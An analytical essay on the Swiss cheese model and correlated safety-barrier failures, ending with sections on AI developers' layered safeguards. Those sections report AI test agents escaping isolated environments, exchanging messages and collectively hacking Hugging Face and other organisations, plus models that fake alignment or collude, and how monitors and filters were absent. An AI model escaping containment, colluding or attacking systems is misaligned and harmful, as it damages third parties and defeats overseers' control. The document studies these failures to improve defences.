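Reason and his colleagues tried to measure latent conditions more directly. With researchers at Leiden University and support from Shell, they developed *Tripod Delta*, a questionnaire that asks staff about concrete signs of trouble, such as missing spare parts or out-of-date procedures. The answers produce a profile of 11 general failure types, including design, training, communication, maintenance management and conflicts between safety and production. These are the "types" of Reason's earlier distinction, and the questionnaire is used to find their tokens before an accident happens.

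A manager can use the profile to decide where to spend money, but not to estimate the probability that a particular barrier will fail, because a training score has no fixed relationship to, say, an operator's chance of missing an alarm. Finding any such relationship would require comparing profiles with barrier tests at many sites.

Norway's offshore regulator collects operators' reports of how often several types of safety equipment, including gas detectors and emergency shutdown valves, fail when tested on each installation. A researcher could use these results to check whether installations with high failure rates for gas detectors also have high failure rates for shutdown valves. Age could explain a correlation, since old platforms may have old valves and old detectors however well the company runs them. Comparing platforms of similar age, or one platform before and after a change of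 management, would partly address this problem.

Equipment tests would still leave out crews, permits and handovers, through which most of the organisational influences at Texas City and Minot operated.

### Cross-cutting findings and Davis-Besse

The NRC looks for shared conditions in its inspections. At the time of the nuclear survey, inspectors could assign each deficiency they found a cause from three *cross-cutting areas*: human performance, the identification and resolution of problems, and a work environment in which people feel able to raise concerns. For example, if a technician does maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector may conclude from this one violation that the plant controls its work badly in general.

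In the first two areas, four or more findings with the same cause within 12 months counted as a theme. If the NRC also doubted the plant's response, it recorded a "substantive cross-cutting issue". The rule is a simple test for correlated holes, because it groups findings by cause, regardless of department or equipment. Its sensitivity depends on the inspectors. In 2010 sites received between 1 and 49 findings with a cross-cutting cause, and a plant that has already attracted attention gets more inspections, which give inspectors more chances to record such findings. Inspectors also chose only the most important cause for each finding, so the rule would have missed a weakness that was always the second most important cause.

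The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is the best-known case in which the shared condition seems to have been serious. In March 2002, workers found that boric acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The lid was more than six inches thick, but at the cavity only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressure. Acid deposits had built up on the lid over several years, and staff had neither fully removed them nor found their source.

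The plant stayed shut for two years while engineers examined its other safety systems. They found that debris could clog the sump that collects leaked cooling water for reuse and damage the high-pressure pumps that inject water into the reactor. Neither problem was physically connected to the corrosion. But if the lid had burst, the reactor would have lost water, and the operators would have needed both the pumps and the sump to keep the fuel from melting.

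The NRC later assessed these weaknesses together and estimated that they had raised the probability of damage to the reactor core by about 6 in 1,000 over the year before the shutdown. The agency treats any increase above 1 in 1,000 as a significant precursor to an accident. Separate assessments would have missed some of this risk, because an analyst looking only at the sump would assume that a large leak is very unlikely, and one looking only at the lid would assume that the pumps and sump work.

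Davis-Besse is weaker evidence for a shared organisational cause than the combined estimate suggests. The design faults in the pumps and the sump were much older than the neglect of the lid. Clogged sumps were also a concern at other American plants with the same kind of reactor, including well-run ones. And engineers will find defects at almost any plant they search for two years. The estimate measures how dangerous the three weaknesses were in combination, regardless of their causes.

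The organisation's role is clearer in the failure to find these problems. The plant missed both the acid on its lid and the faults in its emergency systems, although it had procedures for looking for each.

### Putting organisation into risk calculations

A standard probabilistic risk assessment has no term for management. Its failure rates come from past experience, which reflects good and bad management only on average, and the beta factor and its successors link only groups of similar components. Since the 1990s engineers have proposed several ways to account for management.

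The simplest is the *omega factor*, which Ali Mosleh and his colleagues proposed in the 1990s. It divides a component's failure rate into an inherent part, which would remain under good management, and a part due to the organisation. If ω is the ratio of the second part to the first, the total failure rate is

λ = λ_inherent × (1 + ω)

The hospital model fits this form exactly. Each check has an inherent failure rate of 5 per cent. In the good state ω is 0, and in the poor state it is 10, which gives a failure rate of 0.05 × 11 = 0.55. Since the poor state occurs a tenth of the time, the average ω is 1.

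An analyst who puts this average into the formula gets a failure rate of 10 per cent for each check and 0.0001 for all four. With the same data and the same factor, an analyst who does the calculation once for each state and then averages the two results gets 0.0092 for all four. Using the average raises each layer's failure rate by the right amount but treats the layers as independent. The omega factor therefore captures the shared effect only if the analyst treats ω as uncertain and gives it the same value for every layer in each run of the calculation.

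The *Work Process Analysis Model* (WPAM), which Keyvan Davoudian, Jya-Syin Wu and George Apostolakis published in 1994, traces the dependence to shared work processes. Nuclear plants do much of their work through a few standard processes. Corrective maintenance, for example, goes from a request through planning and scheduling to the repair and the return to service. The analyst looks for combinations of failures that would lead to an accident and identifies which of those failures could result from the same process. If a failed pump and a wrongly set sensor both could, the sensor's ordinary failure probability is too low for this combination. The analyst replaces it with the probability that the sensor is wrong given that the process has already let one error through. In the hospital, the same correction raises the failure rate of the second check from 0.10 to 0.33.

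Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford University, developed the *System-Action-Management* (SAM) framework with Dean Murphy. It works back from the accident to management. The analyst first identifies the failures that would destroy the system, then the decisions and actions that make those failures more likely, and finally how management influences those decisions and actions.

She used this approach in a 1993 analysis of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where 167 people died on 6 July 1988. The night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded. The walls around the equipment could resist fire but not a blast, and the explosion disabled the control room. The diesel fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers. Fire then broke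 open large gas pipelines from neighbouring platforms.

Paté-Cornell traced these failures to a few organisational causes, so one cause could affect a permit, a pump and a repair. The designers had placed dangerous and critical equipment too close together, and managers had given production too much priority over safety. There were also too few experienced people on board, and the way the company put financial pressure on its production units had led to poor inspection and maintenance.

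A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose a platform is lost if a crew starts a pump that is under repair while the fire pumps are on manual. If managers balance production and safety, the crew makes the first mistake with probability 0.01 a year, and the fire pumps are on manual 10 per cent of the time. If managers favour production, the figures are 0.05 and 50 per cent. If the two are independent under either kind of management, then

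P(loss | balanced) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

P(loss | production first) = 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

Favouring production makes each weakness five times as likely and the loss of the platform 25 times as likely.

The logic of the calculation is sound, but nobody has statistics on how often crews make a given mistake under a given style of management, so analysts usually ask experts. In SAM the experts estimate the probability of each action under each kind of management. In WPAM they rate the plant on a list of organisational factors and decide how much each factor matters at each step of a process. The omega factor requires someone to judge how many past failures were the organisation's fault, as HFACS coders do from accident reports.

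Such estimates can still support a decision if the alternatives differ enough. In a 1990 article in *Science*, Paté-Cornell compared two ways to make the steel structures of offshore platforms more reliable. She calculated that improving design reviews would cost about a hundredth as much as achieving the same improvement with more steel. Reviews would still be cheaper if the experts' estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

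An estimate of the total risk is much less robust, because errors about the organisation multiply across layers in the same way as its effects. In the platform example, if favouring production made each weakness only three times as likely instead of five, the risk of loss would rise by a factor of 9 instead of 25. With four layers, the factors would be 81 and 625. Experts who think too well of a company will probably underestimate the failure rate of every layer. If they underestimate each rate by a factor of two across four layers, their estimate of the total risk will be too low by a factor of 16.

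## The dispute over what the Swiss cheese model assumes

An engineer who includes management in a risk calculation has to decide whether it affects several barriers at once. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the Swiss cheese model wrongly treats the barriers as independent. Other critics object that it reduces an accident to a linear sequence of events, that it leads investigators to pursue causes too remote to matter, or that no evidence could count against it. Most of them have the 2000 drawing in mind, and objections that hold for the drawing often don't apply to the theory behind it.

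### Independence and chance

Leveson criticised the Swiss cheese model in a 2011 article that Larouzee and Le Coze quote. She called it another version of the domino model, in which H. W. Heinrich, an early American writer on industrial safety, compared an accident to a row of five falling dominoes. She wrote of the Swiss cheese model that "independence of the barriers is assumed", along with some randomness in whether the holes line up.

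A model cannot both treat barriers as independent and treat them as dominoes, because a domino falls when its neighbour knocks it over. Leveson may have meant only that the domino and Swiss cheese pictures both present an accident as a sequence, which is a fair description of the 2000 drawing. Real barriers are usually partly dependent. In the hospital model, the second check fails 33 per cent of the time after the first has failed, compared with 10 per cent overall.

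Hopkins replies mainly to the domino charge, pointing out that Reason expected the second barrier normally to hold if the first failed. He discusses independence only in a footnote, where he grants that barriers often depend on each other but says this is "not the fault of the model". He is right that no model makes a company's barriers dependent, but a model can still mislead its users about how dependent they are. More helpfully, he writes in the main text that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were not, and that the reasons may come down to a few organisational causes. This is close to the idea of a shared organisational condition.

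Reason had said much the same before the cheese drawing became famous. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) wrote that culture, because it pervades an organisation, is uniquely suited to creating and sustaining "co-linear gaps" in successive defences, or holes that line up. He used this to explain why an unsafe culture is more likely to play a part in organisational accidents than in accidents to individuals. The 2010 results of the nuclear survey fit his view, since safety culture scores were related to reactor shutdowns but not to injuries. Reason also wrote in his 2000 article that mishaps are "far from being random" and tend to fall into recurrent patterns.

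Other phrases in that article do suggest chance. The holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location", and harm usually requires them to "momentarily line up". *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) paraphrased this as holes that open and close at random and sometimes align by chance.

Reason's wording does not require that reading. Suppose each of four checks has a hole that is open a tenth of the time, or 36.5 days a year. If the holes open independently, all four are open together for about 53 minutes a year. If one staff shortage opens them all, they are open together for 36.5 days. The holes open and shut in both cases, but "momentarily" describes the 53 minutes better, and it is a poor description of latent conditions that last for years.

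The drawings are less clear than the text. Reason (1997) published two versions in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, and Hopkins reproduces both. The simpler one labels some holes in the slices as active failures and others as latent conditions, but does not show where either comes from. The fuller one adds the triangle of contributing factors below the barriers, and a reader could take the organisation to be a common source of all the holes. Perneger took the same drawing to mean that each weakness presumably has its own set of causes.

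Leveson's criticism is therefore a useful warning about the 2000 drawing, which shows separate slices with no shared cause behind them and gives a reader no reason to hesitate before multiplying the failure rates. The drawing contains no probabilities, so strictly speaking it cannot assume independence, but it can easily leave that impression. The criticism is wrong about Reason's theory, because he expected one organisation to produce holes that line up. However, his theory includes no estimate of how often they do. An engineer who accepted it would know that the product of the failure rates was too low, but would need the reliability mathematics to find out by how much.

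### Straight lines and feedback

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, divides accident models into three groups. Simple linear models describe a series of events, complex linear models describe latent conditions that combine with unsafe acts, and systemic models describe causes and effects that interact over time. He puts the Swiss cheese model in the complex linear group. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, agrees. He argued in 2006 that a static view of an organisation may lead safety staff to improve its parts one by one and neglect the whole.

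Hopkins answers by distinguishing sufficient causes from necessary ones. The fall of the first domino is sufficient for the fall of the last, because nothing else has to happen. A failed barrier is only necessary, because the accident would not have occurred without it but also needed other failures. This distinction rebuts the idea that Reason's barriers push each other over, but not the complaint that the drawing leaves out real influences between barriers, or between barriers and managers.

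The critics' own methods include shared organisational influences. In the hospital example, the director cuts staff by a tenth, which leaves less time for the X-ray label, the surgeon's signature and the final check.

Leveson's method is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) treats safety as an emergent property, which arises from the interactions between a system's parts, and STAMP explains accidents as failures to control those interactions. An analyst draws the director as a controller above the three departments. Control actions such as staffing, schedules and procedures run down to the departments, and feedback runs back up. The director acts on a mental picture of the departments, which may be wrong. If the only feedback is a monthly count of completed forms, and hurried staff tick the forms without looking, the count stays at 100 per cent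 while the checks get worse, and the director sees no reason to restore the posts. The diagram therefore connects one decision to all three checks and shows why the weakness lasts.

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes work as a set of functions, each with an input, an output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls. In the hospital, the output of the function "assign staff" is a resource for all three checks. If fewer people are assigned, the label may come late, the signature may be careless and the final check may be short. The signature is also a precondition for the final check, so someone in a hurry may be reading a careless signature. Hollnagel borrows the word "resonance" from physics for accidents in which several ordinary variations reinforce each other, although no single function has failed outright.

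| Representation | Where the director appears | Connection to the checks | Influence that the others tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cheese drawing of 2000 | Nowhere | None | None |
| Reason's fuller drawing of 1997 | In the organisation, below the barriers | Latent conditions, acting directly or through unsafe acts | Organisational causes that need no unsafe act |
| STAMP | As a controller above the checks | Instructions and resources down, feedback up | Why the director does not notice the weakness |
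| FRAM | In the function "assign staff" | A resource that every check uses | How one check's result changes the next check |

Both methods also handle Bhopal's temperature alarm well. Switching off the refrigeration had made the alarm useless, but a slice drawing would show the refrigeration and the alarm as two unconnected holes.

STAMP and FRAM are better than the Swiss cheese diagram for finding a shared condition, but no better for measuring its effect. Their diagrams show which influences exist but not how strong they are, so an analyst who wants the probability that all three checks fail still needs to know how often the hospital is short of staff and how much worse each check performs when it is.

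In 1995 Reason drew a vertical version of his model that was close to STAMP, but he soon dropped it. It had double-headed arrows for feedback and represented an accident as a loss of control over risks.

Larouzee and Le Coze defend the Swiss cheese model as systemic because it covers senior decision makers as well as front-line workers. They think the disagreement is about metaphors. Reason imagined pathogens that combine, while Hollnagel followed the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen in imagining people who constantly adapt to their circumstances, sometimes with disastrous results. They add that Reason's drawings show the influence of senior managers better than Rasmussen's drawings or Hollnagel's later work. This is a reasonable criticism of FRAM, which treats a director as one function among many, but not of STAMP, which puts the hierarchy at the centre.

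Larouzee and Le Coze also suggest that some critics had reputations to make and methods to sell. They acknowledge that Reason and Wreathall sold consulting services too. A commercial motive on either side does not settle who is right.

The criticism that the model is static is true of the drawing but only partly true of the text, where the holes move. *Hot cheese* repeats the criticism and proposes a more realistic replacement, but concedes that the original has been used more and more because it is so clear and memorable. The criticism that the model is linear is strongest where the result of one check affects the next, as when the airman at Minot relied on a co-worker's assurance. Reason's theory can count the airman's omission as a hole, but it explains little about how the co-worker's assurance helped to cause it.

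### How far back to look

Reason himself first complained that the model leads investigators to look for remote causes. In his 1997 book, he argued that managers and regulators could solve most problems of human performance more effectively than psychologists could, because these problems concern working conditions. But he also thought that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards distant causes.

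He went further at two conferences in 2003, according to *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004). He said that remote factors do little to explain any particular accident and are mostly beyond a manager's control. They affect many systems at once, and investigators find more of them the longer they look. Because remote factors are also present when nothing goes wrong, only factors closer to the event distinguish an accident from normal work.

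The last point is true of conditions that never change, but not of those that come and go. In the hospital model, the four checks together stop about 91 per cent of errors even in the poor state, so most days in that state may pass without harm. But an error is about 14,600 times as likely to get past all four checks in the poor state as in the good one.

Reason's remark about many systems also needs careful interpretation. A pressure that affects every airline cannot explain why one aircraft crashed and the others landed, but within one organisation, a cause that affects many barriers makes them more likely to fail together.

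Young and colleagues base their argument on an accident at Bangkok on 23 September 1999. A Boeing 747 with 410 people on board landed too far along a flooded runway, aquaplaned and ran off the end. Nobody reported serious injuries. Just before touchdown, the captain had told the first officer, who was flying, to abandon the landing. About four seconds later, the captain pulled back the thrust levers without saying anything or taking control. The Australian investigators, who used Reason's scheme, found deficiencies in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues thought the inquiry should have concentrated on why the captain acted as he did. If his act was irrational, they wrote, "none of the latent failures are relevant".

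That does not follow, because the captain's act explains why the aircraft landed, but the procedures and training may help explain why it did not stop. Both could be necessary causes in Hopkins's sense. Whether better training would have kept the aircraft on the runway depends on braking and speed, which Young and colleagues do not discuss. They are more persuasive when they argue that every organisation has room for improvement, so an investigator who has to find latent conditions will always find some.

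They did not want to discard the model, and thought it might fit railways best. At Clapham Junction, Hatfield and Potters Bar in Britain, poor maintenance of track or signals left the drivers no chance to prevent the accident. At Waterfall in Australia, the weight of the driver's legs held down a foot pedal that should have stopped the train when he became incapacitated.

Young and colleagues also objected to judging conditions by their outcome, and would rather investigators began with the circumstances and worked forwards in time. For example, badly labelled drawers of spare parts, one of the latent conditions that Reason and his co-authors found behind the loss of an airliner's windscreen, look dangerous only after somebody has fitted the wrong bolts. Hopkins replies that hindsight distorts judgement when people want to assign blame, but helps them when they want to prevent the next accident.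 This is a good defence of relabelling the drawers, which costs little even if the labels hardly mattered, but a poor defence of any estimate of how much disorder in the stores adds to the risk, because an investigator using hindsight sees only the occasion on which it mattered.

This criticism is mostly about how investigators use the model. They could address much of it by giving a remote cause more weight if separate evidence connects it to at least two failed barriers. BP's cost cuts at Texas City meet this standard because evidence connects them to training and, less firmly, to staffing. An observation that the company had a poor culture would not meet it without such evidence.

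### A model that no experiment can refute

Several critics have complained that the model doesn't explain how to find slices and holes in a real case. HFACS was one attempt to provide a method. Perneger's survey tested the more basic question of whether people who use the model's diagram agree on what it means.

He recruited volunteers at a conference on health care quality in Amsterdam and through websites. Of 159 usable questionnaires, he analysed the 85 from people who said they knew the model very or quite well. They came from 31 countries, and most worked in health care policy or quality management. They ticked the statements that matched their interpretation of the unlabelled drawing.

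| Statement that Perneger considered correct | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm | 72% |
| A hole is a weakness in defences against error | 64% |
| A hole is a latent error | 33% |
| A hole is an unsafe act | 20% |
| The arrow is the path from hazard to patient harm | 48% |
| An active error appears as one of the holes | 31% |
| Plugging a hole makes health care safer | 89% |
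| Adding a slice makes health care safer | 32% |

On average, respondents gave the answer Perneger considered correct for 15.3 of 23 statements. That is a weak result, because he counted leaving a wrong statement unticked as correct, so someone who ticked nothing would have scored 12. The volunteers were also probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. However, Perneger had not validated the questionnaire, and he initially decided alone which answers were right, although he reclassified two on the advice of other experts. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* suggests one source of the confusion. It praises the distinction between latent and active failures as one of the model's most effective insights, but notes that the picture shows both as holes.

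Perneger did not ask whether holes in different slices tend to occur together, so the survey cannot show whether users assume independence. The last two rows of the table are a hint that they may not. People who believed the barriers were independent should have been keen to add more, yet only a third chose that answer, while nearly nine in ten would plug a hole. In the hospital model, improving the existing checks in bad times also reduced the risk far more than adding a fifth check. The respondents' preference makes sense if the checks share a weakness, but they may just have found a plugged hole easier to picture.

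Larouzee and Le Coze see the model's vagueness as an advantage, since a nurse, an engineer and a regulator can all talk about the same picture. Perneger warns that they may each mean something different by it without noticing.

In a 2006 note co-written with Hollnagel, one of the model's main critics, Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model. He added that many other models, including Freud's, shared this weakness. In 2008 he wrote that practical usefulness mattered more than the truth about accidents, which is mostly unknowable. The criticism that the model cannot be refuted is therefore correct, but it also applies to STAMP and FRAM, because after any accident an analyst can find a control that was inadequate or a function that varied.

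Evidence could refute the narrower claim that the barriers of one organisation get better and worse together. Monthly audits of several barriers in one company would count against it if the failure rates did not rise and fall together. Such a result would not refute the Swiss cheese model, but it would cast doubt on the expectation that Reason expressed in 1998.

### The charge in recent papers

Some researchers still say that the Swiss cheese model assumes failures are random. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers have ignored what safety researchers learned from earlier disasters. They write that safety science has moved beyond the Swiss cheese model, "in which failure is assumed to be random".

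This misdescribes Reason's theory. It contradicts his 2000 article and his explanation of how culture lines up the holes. It is closer to Perneger's paraphrase and to the impression the 2000 drawing can give. Kroll and colleagues also criticise organisations that multiply small failure probabilities for individual components and then ignore the result. That objection is sound, but the model does not prescribe this method of calculation.

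Much of what they recommend instead would have been familiar to Reason. Their lessons include warnings about incentives that reward growth over safety, permanent haste and a reluctance to hear bad news. As an example of haste, they cite the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which was lost after the US Navy cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. In Reason's terms, these problems are latent conditions, and several of them could weaken more than one barrier.

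Critics of the model have a better argument in accidents where every component works as designed and the harm comes from how the components interact. A defender can reply that the design contained a hole, but anyone can say that after any accident. For example, two accounts of Chernobyl contradict each other about the operators, yet an analyst could draw either one as slices with holes. Young and colleagues describe a disastrous series of active errors by operators who disconnected the safety systems. Kroll and colleagues write that investigators found no operator departing from procedure, and they blame interactions between components and an engineering culture that kept poor records of design changes.

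Milder versions of the criticism appear in health care. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* lists the model beside Heinrich's dominoes as a "chain-of-event" model, a label that fits the 2000 arrow better than the 1997 triangle. *Patient safety in dentistry* considers whether dentists should move on from the Swiss cheese model and concludes that understanding has developed since its first author used the model in 2014, but that the earlier research is still valid.

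## AI developers whose safeguards come from one organisation

The companies that develop the most capable AI systems also rely on several layers of protection, and AI safety researchers often use Reason's Swiss cheese model to explain why. Usually one company pays for, builds and tests the layers, and decides when to do without them. In 2026, AI systems being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic, two large American developers, broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies have since explained why several of their safeguards were missing or weak at the time.

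### Techniques that share weaknesses

Researchers used to look for a single way to make AI systems safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that no single technique is reliable enough and that combining several, known as defence in depth, is now a more prominent approach. Google DeepMind cites defence in depth in its plans for preventing misuse, and OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its safety work.

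Dung and Mai use simple arithmetic to show how much the combined risk depends on whether techniques fail independently. A single technique that fails once in 100 times leaves a risk of 0.01. If ten techniques each fail once in ten times, independently of each other, the probability that all ten fail is 0.0000000001. If the ten are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, which is worse than the single good technique. Partial dependence also removes most of the benefit. Ten checks in the hospital model, which also fail a tenth of the time on average, would all fail with probability 0.00025, about 2.5 million times the figure for independent techniques.

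Dung and Mai then compared seven *alignment* techniques, which are ways of training or designing an AI system so that it does not cause harm. Three of them train a language model with feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers. In a variant, another AI system judges them against written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the supervisor is less capable than the model. All three fit easily into companies' existing training methods.

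The other four work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems and uses the combined result to train a stronger one. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would give explanations and answer questions but not pursue goals.

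The table lists the seven conditions that Dung and Mai considered and the techniques that they thought might fail under each.

| Condition | Three feedback techniques | Other four techniques |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can't or won't pay what safety costs | None | Scientist AI and amplification; debate uncertain |
| AI abilities grow very far or in sudden jumps | All three | Debate and Scientist AI |
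| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | All three | Representation engineering, possibly amplification |
| AI systems collude | All except human feedback | Debate, possibly amplification; Scientist AI uncertain |
| Training on one narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave widely | All three | Debate |
| Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it | All three | Debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All three | Debate, representation engineering and amplification |

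The three feedback techniques share five of the seven weaknesses, and two of the three also share a sixth. A company that used all three techniques would have three layers of protection, but any one of the five shared weaknesses could make them all fail. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because they share only the last weakness, but as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has yet built debate into a highly capable system.

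The analysis is exploratory and contains no failure rates. An entry in the table means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques with the same entry may still fail at different times. The table therefore supports the view that the failures are correlated but cannot show how strongly.

Dung and Mai left out the social and organisational side of safety to keep their analysis focused. The only organisational item in their table is the first row, the cost of safety, which they list as a weakness of the expensive techniques. Cost also affects the other rows indirectly, because a developer that is unwilling to pay will choose the feedback techniques, which share nearly all the other weaknesses. Money can thus cause correlated holes by determining which layers a company builds. The choice of cheaper steel at Bhopal worked in a similar way,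 whereas the cuts at Texas City mostly weakened existing layers. Dung and Mai expect private developers to avoid the expensive techniques for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue them.

They also set aside safety tests, monitoring and governance, and consider these promising additions because they differ so much from the training techniques. This difference is a good reason to expect fewer shared technical faults, but it does not rule out a shared organisational condition. At Texas City, the same managers were responsible for the training department and the level transmitter, although the two had little in common. Kroll and colleagues similarly complain that AI safety research in general concentrates on better models, benchmarks and filters.

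### Who is responsible for each layer

The next table covers seven layers at OpenAI and Anthropic. For OpenAI, it draws on the company's technical report on its July 2026 incident and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For Anthropic, it draws on *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and *Voluntary Commitments*.

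| Layer | Who builds, runs or checks it | Gap or exception in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training, which teaches a model to behave well | Company staff, helped by automated monitors | Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Company staff and partners; British and American government institutes and the non-profit METR also test Anthropic's models | Both companies ran hacking tests with fewer safeguards than their public products have |
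| Release thresholds, which state how dangerous a model may be before it needs more protection | At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group, which advises the leadership, and a board committee | Anthropic dropped an advance guarantee from its own policy |
| Output filters, which block dangerous requests and answers | Company staff | Both companies switched them off for the hacking tests |
| Monitoring of what a model writes and does | Company staff | OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover the tests; Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of records afterwards |
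| Containment on isolated computers | Company staff or a testing partner | A partner's system was open to the internet, and neither it nor Anthropic noticed |
| Incident response | Company security staff | OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue |

The company pays for its own staff and computing in all seven rows. Its own employees or leaders made the decisions in the last column, except for the open internet connection, which was a mistake. As far as the companies' accounts show, nobody outside had to approve these decisions.

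The third row is a possible source of correlated error. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses both how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. If its members are too optimistic about AI, they may underestimate the hazard and overestimate how well every layer works, like the experts who think too well of a company in an organisational risk assessment. The companies' documents do not show that this has happened.

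Anthropic also plans its safety work centrally. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and states that many of the goals need "large company-wide efforts". If leaders neglect a subject in such a plan, several departments may neglect it too.

### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI uses ExploitGym to test whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It runs the test on isolated computers and turns off the filters that would normally block such work, to see what the model can do without them. In July 2026, AI *agents* (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) got past the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*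 (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security tool's alarm to an ExploitGym test and found signs of the same communication, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team found that agents had compromised an internal service. It repaired the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the agents' communication or understand its importance.

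The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own tests until 20 July, eight weeks after the first sighting. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

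OpenAI ran these tests without three safeguards used in its public products: the usual filters, the standing instructions to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions. This is a documented shared condition, because OpenAI removed all three layers through one decision about what internal tests needed. OpenAI gives a good reason for turning off the filters, but that reason applies less clearly to the reviewing model, which could have blocked actions outside the test without affecting the measurement inside it.

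The reasoning monitors, which read the chain of thought a model writes out before it acts, were missing for a different reason. OpenAI had concentrated them on its employees' use of AI for programming and on many of its main training runs, and had not applied them to these tests. A shared belief that internal tests were not very dangerous could explain both gaps and the decision on 27 June. OpenAI writes that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time", but it does not trace the on-call decision to that belief, so the connection is an inference.

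A calculation with invented numbers shows how much risk such a choice can add. Suppose a filter, a reviewer, a reasoning monitor and an isolated computer each miss 5 per cent of dangerous actions, independently, and a company turns off the first three during tests, which make up 1 per cent of its runs. Each of those three then misses 5.95 per cent on average. Multiplying the four averages gives about 0.00001, but the true probability that a dangerous action gets past all four is about 0.0005, or 48 times as high. About 99 per cent of the failures happen during tests.

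The real figure could be worse, because hacking tests also produce more dangerous actions than ordinary work does. Anthropic points out that these tests reward persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The layers were therefore missing in the runs where the company most needed them.

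Tests after the incident suggest that the absent layers would have helped a great deal. With the instructions and software of the public product, the models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made these estimates after studying the incident, and it had tuned its monitoring for the analysis to recognise the behaviour that occurred, so they probably overstate how well the same layers would handle something unfamiliar.

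One of OpenAI's lessons is that companies need "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". Its examples of independence are technical, such as two separate barriers between a test and the internet, so that a fault in one does not open the other. Such barriers protect against an attacker, who has to defeat both, but protect less well when a manager exempts a whole class of work from both or staff see an alarm and let the work continue.

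The organisational findings depend almost entirely on what OpenAI has published. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but that nearly all the records it read dated from 7 July or later. Its review therefore largely excluded the sighting in May and most of the response in early July.

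OpenAI's account mentions poor coverage and poor escalation, faults a company can correct without changing its priorities. Its shorter account does not discuss whether deadlines or staffing contributed. BP's own report on Texas City did not name funding decisions as root causes either, and the evidence about the refinery's budget became much clearer when a federal agency investigated. This does not show that money mattered at OpenAI, but it is a reason not to take the omission as evidence that it didn't.

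### Anthropic and the open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Among 141,006 test runs it found six, the earliest from April, in which versions of its model Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for Anthropic, supplied the environment for these runs. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had internet access, although Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it did not.

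According to Anthropic, either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely by verifying that the environment was closed, watching the tests as they ran, or reading the records more thoroughly. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

The mistaken belief that the test was sealed off probably weakened more than one layer. People who believe this have less reason to watch a test closely, just as the Air Force crew at Minot did not post guards for missiles they believed were inert. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk. The same belief was also in the instructions to the model. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it reached were real, which would have undermined its safety training as well.

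That training still worked to some extent in one case. An experimental model stopped on its own after evidence showed that its target was real, though it had already broken into a system by then. An older model continued. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

Both companies missed the same error, so the outside partner did not provide an independent check in this case. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity either.

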